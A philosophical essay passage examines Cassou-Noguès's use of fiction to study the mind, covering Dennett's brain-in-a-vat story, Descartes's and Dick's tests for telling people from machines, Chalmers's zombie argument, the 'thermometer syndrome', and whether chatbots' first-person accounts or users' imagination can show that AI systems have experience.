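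Ismael explains that for Dennett the self is a fiction, useful in everyday talk but with no place in a scientific account of the world. Cassou-Noguès, by contrast, thinks fiction gives us knowledge of the subject.

Part of Dennett's story bears on minimal embodiment. Under Tulsa the radio links fail one after another, until the narrator finds himself "disembodied in Houston". He panics, but without a pounding heart or tingling arms. This looks like the story that Cassou-Noguès rules out on page 294, yet readers follow it easily. Cassou-Noguès could reply that a brain is still part of a body, but a materialist would welcome that answer. A better reply would be to point to what the narrator describes next. He soon has a sinking feeling in bowels that are hundreds of miles away, and later the technicians play Brahms straight into his auditory nerve. Dennett seems to need some remnant of a body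 to keep the episode going.

He also tells it afterwards, when he has a new body and an audience. So even if telling an experience takes a body, the teller may not have needed one to have the experience. The ending is similar. The scientists have kept a computer copy of the narrator's brain running alongside the original, and he carries a switch that selects which one controls his body. When he flips it during his talk, a second voice bursts out and says that for two weeks it has felt everything that happened to the body but could not move or speak. If readers believe this voice, they accept that it was already a subject during the two weeks when it could not tell anyone anything.

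## Can this method tell a person from a machine that behaves the same?

The voice that bursts out at the end of Dennett's story may well come from a computer, and readers who believe the voice have accepted a machine that thinks. Chapter 8 of *Mon zombie et moi* is about philosophers' stories of thinking machines. Several famous thought experiments would fit, but Béal gives the chapter only one sentence and doesn't name the stories Cassou-Noguès chose.

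Cassou-Noguès had already written about machines that pass for people. *Histoires d'hommes-machines* ("Stories of Man-Machines"; Cassou-Noguès, 2005) compares Descartes's imaginary machines with those of science fiction. The article shows how he reads such stories, but it was published five years before the book, so it is not evidence of what chapter 8 contains.

### Speech and emotion as tests

Descartes's model of a machine was a clock. He thought that animals were machines, and that a machine could give every outward sign of hunger, fear or joy. The one thing it could never do was talk, by which he meant using words that respond to the subject at hand, even if they don't follow reason. A madman's words therefore count as talking, but a parrot's don't, because they only express an appetite such as hunger.

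Descartes also made up a story about this test. A child grows up among people and automata, in a place without animals, and learns to recognise a machine by its silence. When the child meets real animals, he takes them for machines too. Descartes wanted to show that only our upbringing stops us from seeing animals as machines.

By the end of the nineteenth century, the model for the automaton had become the calculating machine. Conan Doyle's Dr Watson calls Sherlock Holmes "an automaton" when Holmes fails to notice that a client is beautiful. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), androids chat, joke and lie as well as anyone, but they have no empathy. The bounty hunter Rick Deckard, whose name echoes René Descartes, detects them by describing cruelty to animals and measuring how much they blush and how much their pupils widen. When one suspect, Rachel Rosen,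 fails the test, her uncle says that she grew up on a spaceship and never saw an animal. His story matches the childhood that Descartes imagined, but it is a false excuse, because Rachel is an android.

Cassou-Noguès does not say that either test works. He is studying images of the machine, which can convince people even if no one has justified them. In 2005 he thought it was far from clear that a real machine could ever use ordinary language. Chatbots now do, so Descartes's test can no longer tell a person from a machine.

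The test by emotion also has a weak point, since a machine can learn to imitate emotion from examples, without an exact definition of its signs. Cassou-Noguès reasons that if machines can't imitate emotion, its signs must have no exact definition, because an engineer who could define a blush of shame exactly could build a face that blushed. But nobody gives a language model a definition of grief, and it can still write a convincing account of it because it has learnt from people who wrote about theirs.

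Dick's novel is inconsistent about where emotion comes from. Its characters own a device that uses mild electric shocks to produce any mood they choose. Human emotion therefore seems to have a physical mechanism, which a manufacturer should be able to build into an android. Cassou-Noguès found nothing in the novel to reconcile this with the androids' coldness. Readers follow the story anyway, which is a reason not to treat their acceptance of it as evidence of what a machine could feel.

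### Chalmers's argument

A philosophical zombie would pass both tests, since it talks and blushes exactly as a human does. Chalmers uses this creature in an argument against materialism:

1. Zombies are conceivable, because there is no contradiction in describing a being physically identical to a human but without experience.
2. What is conceivable in this way is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts alone do not settle whether anyone has experience.
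4. If materialism were true, the physical facts would settle it. So materialism is false.

If a world could match ours atom for atom and contain no pain, then pain is something more than the atoms. Critics usually deny either that zombies are really conceivable or that everything conceivable is possible.

Cassou-Noguès's method suggests another way to examine the zombie, which is to test whether I can vary my own experience into the character's and still imagine living it (p. 279). I can imagine losing the feeling in my foot, and then my hearing and my sight, or walking home so absent-mindedly that I remember nothing of the road. I would still live through each of these. To become a philosophical zombie, I would have to lose all experience, which would leave nothing for me to imagine living. Neither Béal nor Cassou-Noguès applies the test to Chalmers's zombie, so this result is an inference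 from page 279.

Cassou-Noguès's later writing on distraction supports it. *Eye See ‘NK Sehr Forreye Ame*, an essay with text by him and images by the artist Gwenola Wagon, starts from a jogger who complained that he couldn't get into "autopilot" during a marathon. It cites Descartes on lute players, who have part of their memory in their hands, and on sleepwalkers who swim across rivers. A runner on autopilot may be as close as a healthy, waking person comes to being a philosophical zombie. But the essay distinguishes this state from that of "a machine without experience". People compare it to a machine for want of a better description, and know the comparison is inadequate.

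The same essay discusses two harder cases for the test. Edgar Allan Poe's Monsieur Valdemar declares "I am dead", and the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient who forgot everything after three minutes and so could not have told his own story. Cassou-Noguès thinks that writing can still give readers a glimpse of lives like these. But neither case helps a reader imagine having no experience, because Sacks's patient had experiences, even if he soon forgot them, and Valdemar has at least something to report.

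None of this refutes Chalmers. I can't imagine living as a stone either, yet stones exist. The test on page 279 is about what I could be, so it rules out a story in which I am a zombie, but not one in which my neighbour is. Chalmers can agree that nobody could imagine being a zombie from the inside, because a zombie has no experience. He only needs the description of a zombie to be free of contradiction.

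Cassou-Noguès's broader hypothesis, that narrative fiction determines what is possible, may even help Chalmers. A novelist can write that the village baker feels nothing, and many readers will go along with it. They have to take the narrator's word for it, because the baker speaks and acts just as a person with feelings would, and the neighbours could never find out. The zombie therefore seems possible if readers only have to follow the story, but not if they have to imagine living it.

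### Other minds

Suppose the zombie baker tells his own story. He says that he gets up at four, that his hands are cold, and that he smells the first loaves. A baker who did have experiences could tell it in the same words. I could easily imagine that morning, but I would be wrong to conclude that the zombie had experienced it.

Being able to imagine life as a robot likewise shows, at most, that such a life is possible in Cassou-Noguès's sense. It doesn't settle whether a particular robot has a mind, which depends on the robot itself. The last chapter of Cassou-Noguès's 2022 book *La bienveillance des machines* opens with a story about the habits of the Vélib', the rental bicycles of Paris. In a review of the same title, Delannay (2022) explains that the story lets objects behave as if they thought. A reader can imagine being a bicycle that waits at its docking station in the rain, without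 suspecting that real bicycles mind getting wet.

Dick proposed a more generous standard in a 1976 essay that Cassou-Noguès quotes. If a machine interrupts its work to help you, he writes, you will gratefully recognise a humanity in it that no analysis of its transistors could explain. People may well react this way, but they would be reacting to the help, and a machine without experience could help them just as much.

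A chatbot that writes in the first person makes this a practical problem. It has learnt from a vast number of texts by people who had bodies and experiences, so it could write "I was tired and my feet hurt" whether or not it had ever felt anything. The book's claim that I need a minimal body to tell my experience wouldn't expose the chatbot, because it would have learnt to describe a body from the same texts. Its story is therefore poor evidence that it has lived through anything. Another person's story is better supported, because she has a body and a brain like mine and didn't learn to say that her feet hurt by reading millions of other people's accounts.

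### The thermometer syndrome

In *La bienveillance des machines*, Cassou-Noguès is concerned more with what machines do to the people who use them than with what machines are. *Bienveillance* means kindness, and he connects it with surveillance. A companion robot that watches over a child or an elderly person for their own good also collects their data.

Cassou-Noguès argues that the word "robot" brings to mind imagined robots as well as real ones. To explain what robots are for us, a philosopher therefore has to consider science fiction and manufacturers' promises, which often go beyond what their products do. One chapter compares a video about the humanoid robot Pepper with Poe's poem about a raven that answers a grieving man's every question with "Nevermore". This approach can explain how people come to see kindness in Pepper, but it can't show that Pepper is kind.

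The book's first chapter is about devices that tell people what they feel. Cassou-Noguès had an uncle who looked at the outdoor thermometer to decide whether he was hot. Cassou-Noguès calls his uncle's habit the "thermometer syndrome". In a passage Delannay quotes, he defines it as leaving a machine to decipher what should be an inner, first-person experience. Some phone apps now use a person's data to tell them their mood. Cassou-Noguès asks whether we can imagine a future in which we need a device to check whether we are in pain, as we do with a fever.

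Cassou-Noguès had discussed a similar device ten years earlier in *Lire le cerveau*. Glon's review of that book, *La boîte à idées*, describes the "autocerebroscope", a machine imagined by the philosopher Herbert Feigl in the late 1950s that shows me my own brain states as they happen. Suppose I have a toothache and the machine shows no matching brain state. I could decide that the machine is wrong, or start to doubt what I mean by pain. Feigl used the device to consider whether each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Glon objects that philosophers now reasonably regard this theory as obsolete.

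Her objection has less force against the 2022 book, because people can defer to a device that doesn't work. According to Delannay, Cassou-Noguès holds that no machine can decode a brain and all the thoughts in it. The device gets its authority from people's trust in science and from a wider set of unspoken beliefs. One of the book's stories compares neuroscience to palm-reading, since both involve an expert who claims to read the truth about a person from their body.

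Cassou-Noguès also fears that such devices make the mind "flat". An app gives each state one label, whereas Sigmund Freud thought that dreams have hidden meanings. If the app labels me sad, I may stop wondering what else I feel.

The uncle presumably still felt something on a hot day, even if he relied on the thermometer to name the feeling. The syndrome could not spread to all of his experience. He had to see the thermometer in order to read it, and if he had needed a device to know what he saw, he would have needed another to read that one. So even a severe case would not be a philosophical zombie. But if I say "I am unhappy" only because I read it on my phone, I am passing on a reading, and my words are no longer good evidence of how I feel.

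### Zombie work

The 2022 book also gives the word "zombie" a third sense, taken from the zombies of television series, which are blind to the world and to their own survival and notice only what they desire. Cassou-Noguès thinks television and the internet have to put viewers in a similar state for advertising to work on them. Viewers contribute their bodies and minds to this, and their desire makes the advertised goods more valuable, so he counts watching as a form of labour, which he calls "zombie work". These zombies have their heads on their shoulders, and they have experience, though of a narrow kind.

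In 2022 Cassou-Noguès believed that no machine could take over this work. An ad blocker can "watch" a perfume commercial in my place, but that doesn't make the perfume any more desirable. In their later essay, he and Wagon are less certain, because generative AI can write my comment under the video or tell me whether to say "Wow" or "Boo".

Whether a machine could do the work depends on what gives the perfume its value. If a subject has to want the perfume, the work still needs someone who has conscious experience. But if the value comes from reactions that other people copy, a machine could supply them. So could a philosophical zombie, which would say "Wow" and buy the bottle. The manufacturer couldn't tell the zombie from a person and would have no reason to care about the difference. Cassou-Noguès does not make this comparison himself.

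### ChatGPT and the welfare of AI systems

Cassou-Noguès's public statements on AI since 2023 have mostly been about its effects on people. Roux (2023) interviewed him for Swiss radio about ChatGPT and fake news in *ChatGPT and the Bene-veillance of Machines*. *The pyromaniac images*, by Cassou-Noguès and Wagon, tells stories about two estate agents who alter reality with an image generator. Cassou-Noguès (2025) discussed that book on French radio in *AI generated images induce a new form of life*, where he argued that such images add to the environmental crisis and help people avoid thinking about it.

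Cassou-Noguès comes closest to the question of telling people from machines in his essay with Wagon, where he states that "the machine does not write". He means the gesture of writing, with its habit, fatigue and pleasure, which he compares to running. His claim is about how somebody produces a text, and it could be true even if nobody could tell from the text whether a person or a machine had produced it.

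Cassou-Noguès did try to tell from a text whether AI had been used to write it. In an undergraduate course, half of the students wrote alone and half with AI, and the class then marked the texts without knowing which were which. He reports that the AI texts were easy to recognise. But one of them, on environmental ethics, surprised him by dwelling so much on the environmental crisis, until a student pointed out that it never mentioned that humans had caused the crisis. The rest of the class had found the human cause so obvious that they hadn't noticed the omission.

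He also borrows Jean Lassègue's idea of an "inverted Turing test", in which human writers must prove they are not machines. His own attempt was the sentence in the essay's title, "Eye See ‘NK Sehr Forreye Ame". Read aloud, it is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" in a French accent, with "think" sounding like "sink". He expected the machine to miss the joke. ChatGPT identified what he was doing and decoded everything except "think", which it could do whether or not the sentence was true of ChatGPT itself.

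AI developers disagree about the welfare of such systems. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, holds that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Cassou-Noguès's method can help explain why users find it easy to imagine being Claude, and how stories about suffering robots influence what users regard as cruel. It can't settle whether Claude has any experience, because users could imagine being Claude even if it had none.
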